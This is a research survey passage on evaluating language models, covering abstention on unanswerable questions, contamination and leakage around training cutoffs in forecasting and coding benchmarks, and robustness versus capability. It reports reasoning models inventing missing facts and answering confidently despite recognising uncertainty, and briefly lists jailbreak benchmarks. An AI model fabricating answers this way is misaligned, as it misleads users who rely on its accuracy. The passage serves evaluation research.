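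### Different questions and later cutoffs

The 2020 and 2023 quizzes contain different questions, so the later ones may be harder. This weakens the inference that DecodingTrust draws from the fall in meaningful accuracy, from 91% to 74% for GPT-4. It matters less for comparisons on identical questions, such as the effect of adding "I don't know" or the finding that GPT-4 declined twice as many of the 263 questions from 2023 as GPT-3.5 did. Extra difficulty would have to be extreme to explain why GPT-4's refusal rate rose fivefold between quizzes of the same kind.

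A second problem is that the 2023 questions now fall before current models' cutoffs. Glockner and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4 Turbo, released later that year, already knew many of the answers. A current model should answer these questions, but it still gets full credit for declining under a reliability score based on them.

Evaluators could reuse old questions by telling a current model to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tested such instructions on events the models could date correctly, with pretend cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The models often used the later knowledge anyway. Repeating the instructed role and then having the model recall facts relevant to the question worked best but did not fully prevent this.

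The better solution is to keep the design and replace the questions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* did this, but its newest questions already fall within the period that Claude Fable 5.1's training data covers.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The datasets mix answerable questions with ones that a model should not answer directly because nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the model's information is stale, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a necessary fact, or the user's intention is unclear. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

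The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Abstaining includes asking for clarification, correcting a false premise or, when the facts change over time, giving an approximate answer with a warning about the training cutoff. The table shows average percentages across the datasets for nine of the models. Accuracy covers only answerable questions.

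| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80 | 43 |

Making Llama 3.1 fifty times larger raised its abstention recall by only two points. Recall varied much more between datasets, from nearly perfect on questions with no known answer to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details.

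To identify stale questions, Kirichenko and colleagues compared FreshQA's answer keys from October 28 and December 18, 2024, and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed. They chose dates on either side of the latest training cutoff among their models. Models that were more accurate on the other FreshQA questions tended to abstain less on the unanswerable ones. A general readiness to answer could explain both the higher accuracy and the lower abstention.

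The labels are unsuitable for models with earlier cutoffs. Suppose an answer changed in June 2024 and then stayed the same until December. The question counts as answerable, but GPT-4o, with a reported cutoff of October 2023, could not have learned the new answer. Even a model with the latest cutoff can't tell from a question whether the answer changed during those seven weeks. The best response to any fast-changing question is probably an answer that gives its date and warns that it may be outdated, but the test counts this as excessive caution whenever the fact stayed the same.

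A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time. But its prompt included the correct abstention label for the question, with a warning that the label might be wrong. This could have biased the judge towards finding abstentions where they were appropriate and overlooking them elsewhere, which would make the tested models look better than they were. The judge prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) has the same feature.

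### Reasoning models

The clearest result of AbstentionBench is that two models became more accurate after training to reason step by step, but abstained less often when they should have. DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with this training, gained 3 points in accuracy but lost 20 in abstention recall, while s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 32B, gained 5 and lost 28. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average loss in recall as 24%, meaning percentage points. Because each pair shares the same underlying model, differences in size or original training data cannot explain the loss.

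The loss also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of standard problems by deleting the information that preceded the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention got worse on one mathematics dataset and did not improve on another.

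They suspect that the training reward is responsible. Reasoning models usually train on problems with checkable answers and receive credit only for correct ones, so a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer. The Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, provide some support. Training on preference data, which pairs better responses with worse ones, raised average abstention recall by 10 points for both the 8B and 70B versions. The next stage, which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, lowered it by 2 points and 1 point, respectively. These small losses suggest that the reward alone does not explain the drops of 20 and 28 points.

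Reasoning models don't always abstain poorly. OpenAI's o1 had an abstention recall of 66%, about the same as most ordinary models, although there is no version of o1 without reasoning to compare it with. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without making them decline many more answerable questions.

Later work supports the main finding and suggests a remedy. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, cites another 2026 study that found the same harm from reasoning training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reports that abstention improves when training rewards shorter reasoning, which is consistent with s1.1's results at different lengths.

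*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains models to write "I don't know" in a fixed form and tests them on 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. A program can recognise the exact phrase, so scoring needs no judge. But AbstentionBench labels prompts only as answerable or unanswerable, and it gives "I don't know" full credit even when a better response exists. For example, a model asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds should say that leopards have no wings.

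### Whether refusal shows awareness of ignorance

A model may decline a question because it has detected a gap in its knowledge, or because it learned in training to decline questions of that kind. A recent date is an obvious cue to decline. The text of an example news question in *DecodingTrust* begins with the day's date. If the 2023 questions began the same way, GPT-4 could have declined many of them based on the date alone.

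Developers can train a model directly to say "I don't know." *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses to questions about invented events, set in a fictional world where its knowledge ends in December 2035. For events dated 2036 or later, the better response is to say that they fall after the cutoff. A model could learn this by comparing the event's year with the cutoff year, without checking what it knows. The method also includes questions about invented events from 2030 to 2035, which the model should decline to answer because it has no record of the events. It can't identify these questions by date alone.

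A well-placed refusal helps the user whatever prompted it, as long as the cue works. A model that relies on dates to decide when to refuse will fail on questions that do not mention one, such as "Who is the prime minister?", and may decline a question about Woodson's doctorate because the question appeared in a 2023 quiz.

GPT-4's results also suggest that it was doing more than reading dates. When the "I don't know" option was available, it declined 188 more of the 2020 questions and got 142 fewer right. It had therefore been right on roughly 76% of the questions it then declined, compared with 96% of those it still answered. These figures are approximate because they come from totals, but they suggest that GPT-4 tended to decline questions on which it was less reliable. It detected those questions only crudely, since it would have got about three quarters of the ones it declined right.

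Models can also show signs of recognising a problem but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Pęzik and colleagues describe a similar contradiction in models that state a cutoff earlier than their real one, yet invent facts about events long after it. Refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can detect its own ignorance.

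A better test compares questions from the same period, so that a model cannot rely on dates to judge what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) asks models about 2,226 facts and, in separate prompts, whether they know each one. Within each period, a model that is aware of what it knows should answer much more accurately on the facts it claims to know than on the others. Comparing only the total numbers of known and claimed facts would not be enough, because a model could know half the facts and claim to know the other half.

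The same approach would work for the news quizzes. After a model declines a question, the evaluator can require it to choose one of the four original options. If it scores close to chance (25%) on these questions, its refusals were justified. If it scores as high as on the questions it chose to answer, something other than a lack of knowledge made it decline.

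## Why a fall in scores after the cutoff is hard to interpret

Evaluators often compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. A lower score on the later questions may mean that the model memorised the earlier answers or that it is not robust to new conditions. But other causes can produce the same fall, and some kinds of memorisation produce no fall.

### What a fall could mean

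Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, used training cutoffs as natural experiments on contamination, since a model's training data can cover items from before its cutoff but not later ones. LiveCodeBench supports the same comparison because its problems come from dated programming contests. Evaluators can flag possible contamination when a model does much better on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. LiveBench also relies on new questions to limit contamination.

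Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, argue that this check cannot identify the cause of a fall. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2023, and it predicts which countries will enter a recession more accurately for 2023 than for 2024. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Cause | What happened | Does the 2023 score overstate the model's forecasting ability? |
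|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data included the test questions and their answers | Yes |
| Temporal leakage | The training data included news of the 2023 recessions, though not the questions | Yes |
| Recency effect | The training data described the economy of 2023 in detail but not that of 2024 | No |
| Question difficulty | Recessions were harder for anyone to predict in 2024 | No |
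| Poor robustness | The model relied on economic patterns that stopped holding in 2024 | No |

With a recency effect, the model really is better at questions about 2023, but users should not expect the same accuracy on questions about later years. If there is temporal leakage, its answers partly reproduce outcomes described in its training data, and searching that data for copies of the test questions will not detect the leakage. A stale answer key can also hide a fall by lowering scores on the older questions.

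### Scoring forecasts against a crowd

Zhang and Stadie studied backtests, in which a model makes predictions as of a past date about events whose outcomes are now known. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 has an error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

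To allow for differences in difficulty, Zhang and Stadie measured how much better the model did than a crowd of human forecasters who gave the event probability c:

improvement = (c − y)² − (p − y)²

If the crowd says 0.6, the model says 0.8 and the event happens, the improvement is 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12.

Zhang and Stadie took 1,646 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding forecasting questions and archives models' predictions from before the outcomes are known. The questions originated on four forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus, and were resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. Each has a crowd forecast from before the outcome.

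### A fall with no answers to memorise

They then ran the before-and-after check on questions where it should have shown no difference. They tested five leading models, each only on questions resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so no outcome should have been in the training data. They split each model's questions at the median date and subtracted its average improvement over the crowd on the later half from its average improvement on the earlier half.

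GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored significantly higher on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual check would have flagged all four. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of 0.017 that was not significant.

MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those months, the gaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The gap therefore seems to depend on how long a period the questions cover. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the recency effect, since a model knows more about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later.

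This explanation depends on the stated cutoffs being accurate. In Li and colleagues' *FinCutBench* tests, the effective cutoffs of two OpenAI models were two and four months later than the stated dates, which exceeds the 30-day margin used here. GPT-5.5's stated cutoff is December 2025, so if its training data ran slightly late, it could have learned some outcomes from January and February 2026. Restricting the test to March onwards would remove those questions, and the gap would shrink for that reason too. However, late training data are unlikely to explain all four gaps, because GPT-5's questions cover more than a year and a half.

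Comparing the models with the crowd may also not fully account for differences in difficulty. The crowd can read the latest news and the models cannot, so the models will fall further behind on questions where fresh news matters more. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that scores can fall with little or no memorisation, but weaker evidence that recency is the only cause.

### Why more questions do not settle it

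Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone cannot reveal how much leakage has inflated them. Let m be a model's average error on questions from before its cutoff, and m₀ the error it would have had using only legitimate knowledge. The inflation is

B = m₀ − m

The test reveals m but not m₀. Errors on later questions do not supply m₀ either, because the model's legitimate knowledge may be better or worse for the later period. If leakage never makes forecasts worse on average, m₀ is at least m, and no Brier error can exceed 1. The inflation therefore lies somewhere in the interval

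0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m

and every value in it is consistent with the same scores. For a model with an average error of 0.15, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Another million questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely, but would provide no information about m₀.

The upper end is unrealistic because it assumes that, without leakage, the model would be certain and wrong about every question. If we assume instead that it would do no worse than always answering 0.5, the inflation is at most 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. There could still be no inflation, or more than any of the gaps above.

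Level scores before and after the cutoff also do not prove that the test is uncontaminated, because a model might find the older questions harder but make up the difference with memorised outcomes.

### How much a partial memory is worth

A model need not remember an outcome fully to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe leakage as a pull on the forecast h that the model would have made from legitimate knowledge:

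p = (1 − w) · h + w · y

The weight w is 0 if the model makes no use of the leaked information and 1 if it simply reports the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w)² · (h − y)², so leakage reduces the error by

w(2 − w) · (h − y)²

Suppose the forecast would have been 0.4 for an event that happens, with a squared error of 0.36. Moving the forecast halfway to the truth (w = 0.5) raises it to 0.7 and cuts the error to 0.09. This reduction of 0.27 is 75% of what the model would gain from memorising the outcome completely. Even w = 0.3, which raises the forecast only to 0.58, gives 51% of the full gain.

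The benefit of leakage also depends on how surprising the event was. If the model would have assigned the event a probability of 0.9 anyway, its squared error would have been only 0.01, and remembering the outcome perfectly could reduce that error by at most 0.01. Leakage therefore helps most on surprising events that the training text covers well. The percentage of a test's outcomes that appeared in the training data is a poor guide to how much leakage raised the score.

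The 75% figure applies only to squared errors. If a model would solve a programming problem 20% of the time, a 50% chance of reproducing a memorised solution raises its success rate by 40 percentage points to 60%, half the possible gain. The formula also assumes that leaked information always helps, but training text can mislead, for example when it contains a confident prediction of an election result that turns out to be wrong.

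### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Evaluators cannot work out m₀ from the scores, so they need outside information. One option is to look for a sudden jump in error at a known cutoff, a method economists call regression discontinuity. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, covering the week after the cutoff almost as well as the week before. But memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a jump in error there measures the leakage.

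This method needs an accurate cutoff date, and it measures leakage only near that date. It also assumes a sharp boundary, but in practice the jump is smaller because training data contain little text about the last weeks before a cutoff, and because some events are effectively decided before they happen, such as an election with a clear leader in the polls. Li and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall eight months before its effective cutoff, so a model's memory of outcomes may fade over a similar period.

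The other option is to subtract the change in error of a control model that cannot have been trained on any of the outcomes, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose a model's error rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.23 on the same questions. The estimated inflation is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, so the adjusted error for the earlier period is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16.

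The control doesn't have to be as accurate as the model under test, but its scores must change by the same amount as that model's would without leakage. A very weak model may have little recent knowledge to lose, so its scores stay level and the stronger model's natural decline looks like leakage. The control's cutoff must also be earlier than all the questions, which puts it further from the events than the tested model's cutoff. This makes it difficult to find a control with the same recency effect.

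Zhang and Stadie also tried rewording each question several times and checking the errors for a pattern that would indicate leakage. This method can detect partial leakage but not measure it, and it failed a reliability check on real models.

### Tests with planted leakage

Zhang and Stadie tested these methods on leakage they had created themselves, so that the right answer was known. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on about 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news reports about 988 ForecastBench questions. Only one copy's reports included the outcomes. All 988 questions were resolved before April 2026, which served as an artificial cutoff.

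The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64. With no reports, the two copies' errors differed by 0.003. The leaky copy's advantage was about 0.01 with one report, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. At 64 reports, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The w(2 − w) formula predicted the advantage within the margin of error in seven of ten groups. It overestimated the advantage on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the leaked outcomes.

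At the artificial cutoff, the leaky copy's error jumped by 0.052 and the clean copy's by 0.012. The jump appeared where it should have, but it was about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. In the reports, 83% of outcomes were "no", and the leaky copy shifted its forecasts toward "no" on every question. This shift did little harm before the cutoff, when fewer than a fifth of outcomes were "yes", but it made forecasts worse after the cutoff, when 36% were. Part of the jump therefore came from worse forecasts after the cutoff rather than inflated scores before it. A jump can show that contamination affected the scores, but evaluators can't subtract it to get a corrected score.

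The simple before-and-after comparison was also correct in this experiment, with a gap of 0.053 for the leaky copy and 0.001 for the clean one. The reports without outcomes improved the clean copy's forecasts on the topics they covered but did not cause a false alarm like those for the five leading models. The experiment therefore shows that the methods respond to leakage, but not that they can distinguish it from a strong recency effect.

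### Results for recent models

Zhang and Stadie combined the two methods to test four recent models. They compared each model with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 on questions from the 90 days before and after that model's cutoff. Both comparison models have January 2026 cutoffs, so their scores should not jump at the other models' cutoffs. The last column gives the smallest jump the test could reliably detect.

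| Model | Stated cutoff | Estimated jump | Smallest detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps was significant. However, the leakage planted in the Qwen model produced a jump of 0.052, which is below the detectable level for all four models, so leakage on that scale could easily have gone unnoticed.

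A different comparison did suggest leakage in GPT-5.5. ForecastBench holds predictions that two related models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1, made before the outcomes were known, so these cannot contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124. But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, against 339 after it, and the same method produced changes of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest that the other comparison found a smaller drop because its control models may have memorised the same outcomes from before December. The evidence of leakage still needs to be confirmed with more questions.

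Zhang and Stadie also applied difference-in-differences to five models that had done better on older questions, with GPT-5 as the control. No model showed significant leakage after the adjustment. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leakage estimate for Qwen3.5 rose to 0.055, which illustrates how a poor control can create apparent leakage. The result for Qwen3.5 is hard to interpret because its developer gives its cutoff only as 2026. Zhang and Stadie divided the questions at July 2025, so outcomes on both sides may have been in the training data, and equal leakage on both sides would cancel out.

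The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from older models on LiveCodeBench. Relative to models with 2025 cutoffs, GPT-4o's first-attempt solve rate fell by 9.0 percentage points after its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points after its April 2024 cutoff. Harder problems cannot easily explain these drops, because each model had a significant drop at its own cutoff but not at the other's. The figures compare averages over the 160 days before and after each cutoff, so a gradual decline could contribute, but a steady decline should also have appeared at the other dates Zhang and Stadie tested.

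### When removing old questions changes the ranking

Leakage and recency can also affect comparisons between models, since developers train them on data up to different dates. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate probabilities for questions from Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. The main set had 208 questions. A "clean" set had 94, all resolved after September 1, 2025, later than every model's stated cutoff. The two sets shared 48 questions.

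The models' rankings on the two sets correlated at only 0.53, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from second place to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Douven also averaged the forecasts of the ten commercial cloud models and the five small models run on a local computer, separately for each group. The small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the cloud models' on the main set but only 8.9% worse on the clean one.

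Douven attributes the fall in scores to contamination. All 11 models with enough questions from before their cutoffs were more accurate on those than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. On only the 48 clean questions from the original set, the two groups differed by 13.4%, so the 46 questions added later do not account for most of the fall.

None of this separates memorised outcomes from recent knowledge. The cloud models' average Brier score worsened from 0.254 on the main set to 0.312 on the clean set, while the small models' stayed almost level, at 0.345 and 0.340. We can't conclude from the small models' scores that the clean questions were no harder, because always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, so these models had no forecasting skill to lose. They are a poor control for the same reason as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The cloud models also did worse than a constant 0.5 on the clean set.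 Much of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups may only mean that both forecast badly when they lacked current information.

Some of the rankings will also have changed by chance, because 94 questions are too few to reliably rank models with similar scores. Comparing rankings on random subsets of the same size would show how much they change by chance. The results are still a good reason not to rank forecasting models on old questions, since either leakage or recency would favour models with later cutoffs.

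A before-and-after comparison also depends heavily on which cutoff date is used. Douven gives GPT-5.4's cutoff as September 2024, but Zhang and Stadie give it as August 2025. With the later date, well over 100 of the questions that Douven counted as coming after the cutoff would have come before it. Douven found that moving the cutoffs by one month made little difference to the results, but these two dates are 11 months apart.

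### Contamination that produces no fall

A question published after a model's cutoff may still closely resemble one in its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if the wording differs but learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. They looked for such duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched all the data from its later training stages and 1% of the rest, and used language models to judge the closest matches.

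They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a test from the contest site CodeForces. Developers usually remove contamination by looking for shared strings of text, but this misses most of these duplicates. The best single method removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9%.

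Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and measured its accuracy on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed the contamination. If old questions from a benchmark with dated questions help a model answer new questions of the same type, its scores could also rise on both sides of the cutoff. An equal gain on both sides cancels out in Zhang and Stadie's methods.

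In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues used 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data. Accuracy on the MuSR questions without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they found no natural duplicates for MuSR, so they created artificial ones. The size of the effect also varied between benchmarks. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 7 points on the half without duplicates and by only 2 points on the half with them.

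It is also debatable whether such gains are contamination or ordinary learning. Spiesberger and colleagues call them "shallow generalization" because they mostly did not carry over to related tests. But on the test they compared with MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the 24% or so expected from guessing, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

Rewording can also hide contamination. Zhang and Stadie cite *Test of Time* (2026), which found no decline after the cutoff on questions that language models had written or reworded, even though the tested models had been exposed to the material. In their formula, rewording lowers w because the tested model relies less on what it memorized.

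Similar scores before and after the cutoff are therefore only weak evidence that a test is uncontaminated. In *LongSocialBench*, Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models multiple-choice questions about long online discussions, with the full text supplied. To check for contamination, they compared scores on Stack Exchange discussions from 2008 to 2018 with scores on Hacker News discussions from early 2026. The models averaged 43.6% on the older discussions and 44.9% on the newer ones, so there was no sign that seeing the older pages in training had helped.

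Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out contamination. The two sites also differ in ways that could hide an effect, since reply chains have an average depth of about 13 on Hacker News and 2 on Stack Exchange. Some of the newer discussions may also predate Claude Opus 4.7's January 2026 cutoff. The most likely reason for the level scores is the task itself. The models had the discussion text in front of them, and people wrote the questions specially for the benchmark, so a model that had memorised an old discussion would still have to work out the answers.

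## Is out-of-distribution performance a separate part of trustworthiness?

Even when leaked answers and recency effects don't affect a score, it is still unclear what the score measures. *DecodingTrust* and *TrustLLM* list out-of-distribution robustness beside properties such as fairness and privacy, which suggests that it can vary independently of a model's other qualities. Robustness might instead be ordinary ability measured on unusual questions, a mixture of unrelated abilities, or a label that nobody can apply to a model whose training data are secret.

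### Four answers

One reason to treat out-of-distribution performance as a separate part of trustworthiness is that people give models inputs nobody tested, and accuracy on familiar data does not reveal which models will fail on them. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports an extreme example, in which researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All did about equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 4% to 76% on one of the 30 question types in HANS, a test designed to expose reliance on superficial cues.

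Official frameworks also name robustness separately from accuracy. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a section of the American standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Robustness and accuracy both fall under one of these, "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. NIST equates robustness with generalizability, a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, and warns that robustness and accuracy can conflict. But it also says that measures of accuracy should show that results generalise beyond the training conditions, so the two terms overlap. NIST is now revising the framework.

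Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analyse Article 15 of the Act, which requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They interpret robustness as covering unintentional problems, including distribution shift, and cybersecurity as covering deliberate attacks. The Act defines neither robustness nor consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in accuracy over time could count as consistency, though a system with consistently low accuracy would also meet that standard. They also point out that researchers often measure robustness as the gap between two accuracies, so the choice of accuracy metric affects how robust a system appears. Their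 analysis predates the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act to simplify its implementation.

Both documents show that public bodies want developers to check robustness as well as accuracy. A regulator could reasonably want this even if the two nearly always went together, so the documents are not evidence that models often have one without the other.

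The opposing view is that performance under shift mostly reflects general ability. Across thousands of image models, standard accuracy closely predicted shifted accuracy on many pairs of tests, and most special robustness methods did not raise shifted accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicted. If that holds generally, the way to improve performance under shift is to build better models, and a separate robustness score adds little information. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safetywashing* that, when scores overlap like this, a developer could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in a "safety" score as progress in safety.

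Alternatively, robustness may be several different skills, such as understanding a film review rewritten in biblical English, knowing who won last week's election and declining to answer when the facts are missing. A model may have one of these without the others. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 lost less accuracy than GPT-3.5 on most of the rewritten reviews but far more on later news, largely because it declined more of the questions. Averaging such results gives a number with no clear meaning, even if each skill is worth measuring.

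Finally, the label "out-of-distribution" may be ill-defined for a model with undisclosed training data, because outsiders cannot tell which tests it applies to. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls the evaluation of pretrained models a "fundamental open problem" for this reason. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on film reviews and tests it on restaurant reviews. The drop in accuracy depends on how the test differs from all the training data, including the pretraining text, which may contain thousands of restaurant reviews. On this view, the claim that a commercial model is robust to distribution shift is untestable.

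### Correlating robustness with general ability

Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They put models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and common sense, into a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then calculated the first principal component, PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is

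capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For 26 chat models, this component accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the benchmarks. The last step was to correlate the capability scores with the scores on each safety benchmark using Spearman's method, which compares only the order of the models. A correlation of 100% means both scores rank the models identically. For vision models, accuracy on ImageNet served as the capability score.

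In the table, a higher robustness score is always better, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less robust.

| Robustness test | Inputs | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5 |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other alterations | 65.5 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word substitutions | 45.8 |
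| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −31.4 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote and refined | −42.8 |
| GCG | Jailbreaks with computed suffixes | −28.4 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9 |
| PGD | Images with tiny computed changes | −41.8 |

For comparison, pairs of ordinary language benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. ANLI and AdvGLUE are therefore about as closely tied to general ability as ordinary benchmarks. The unaltered tasks behind AdvGLUE had a correlation of 61.7%, so altering them did not weaken the link to general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks, by contrast, did not rise with ability. These figures are rough because they come from only 26 models. The 95% interval for AdvGLUE++ runs from about 10% to 70%, and two of the three negative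 correlations for jailbreaks could be due to chance.

These results support the view that robustness is several things, since scores on some robustness tests agree almost perfectly with ability while scores on others appear to disagree with it. The results provide less evidence about distribution shift, because the six language tests all use adversarial inputs and ImageNet-A is the only test of natural shift. None of the tests involves facts that are new or have changed.

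A high correlation also doesn't mean a shift is harmless, because it reflects only how the models rank. If every model lost 30 points of accuracy, the shifted test would add nothing for someone choosing the best model, but a hospital deciding whether any model was good enough would need to know about the loss. Much of the disagreement between the first two views comes from these different uses of a score.

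Whether a property looks distinct can depend on how evaluators measure it. Ren and colleagues showed this for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. If a model is right with probability a when its confidence is c, then

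Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 85% of the time. The first model is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. The second is overconfident but gets a better score, 0.14, because it is more accurate. Forecasting tests that compare models by Brier score therefore partly measure accuracy, even when they are meant to compare how well models estimate their own uncertainty.

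Robustness research has had a similar problem. According to Ren and colleagues, early work on corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved towards metrics more closely correlated with it. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

### Exceptions to the line

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where developers would be wrong to choose models by their standard accuracy, because it did not reliably predict shifted accuracy. They started with ten networks trained to detect tumours in Camelyon17's tissue samples, each from a different random starting point. They then retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. To cover a wider range of solutions, they also used a method that pushes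 24 copies of the last layer to rely on different features.

Within a single network, accuracy on samples from the new hospital often fell as standard accuracy rose. With the more varied copies, it first rose and then fell, which suggests that beyond some point the network was fitting features specific to the original hospitals. Earlier studies could easily have missed this decline. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared, leaving a vertical line of models with nearly equal standard accuracy and very different accuracy under the shift.

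They found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets, including *Wild-Time*'s collection of arXiv titles. There, the stage of training that gave the best accuracy on papers from the training period did not give the best accuracy on later papers. Such a trade-off can arise when a feature predicts the label well in the training data but poorly afterwards. For example, a model that relied heavily on the phrase "neural network attack" as a sign of computer security would do well on older papers and badly on newer ones.

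Sanyal and colleagues found that mislabelled training data can reverse the usual positive relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Training time mattered here too, because on satellite images the relationship stayed positive when they stopped training before the model had fitted all the wrong labels.

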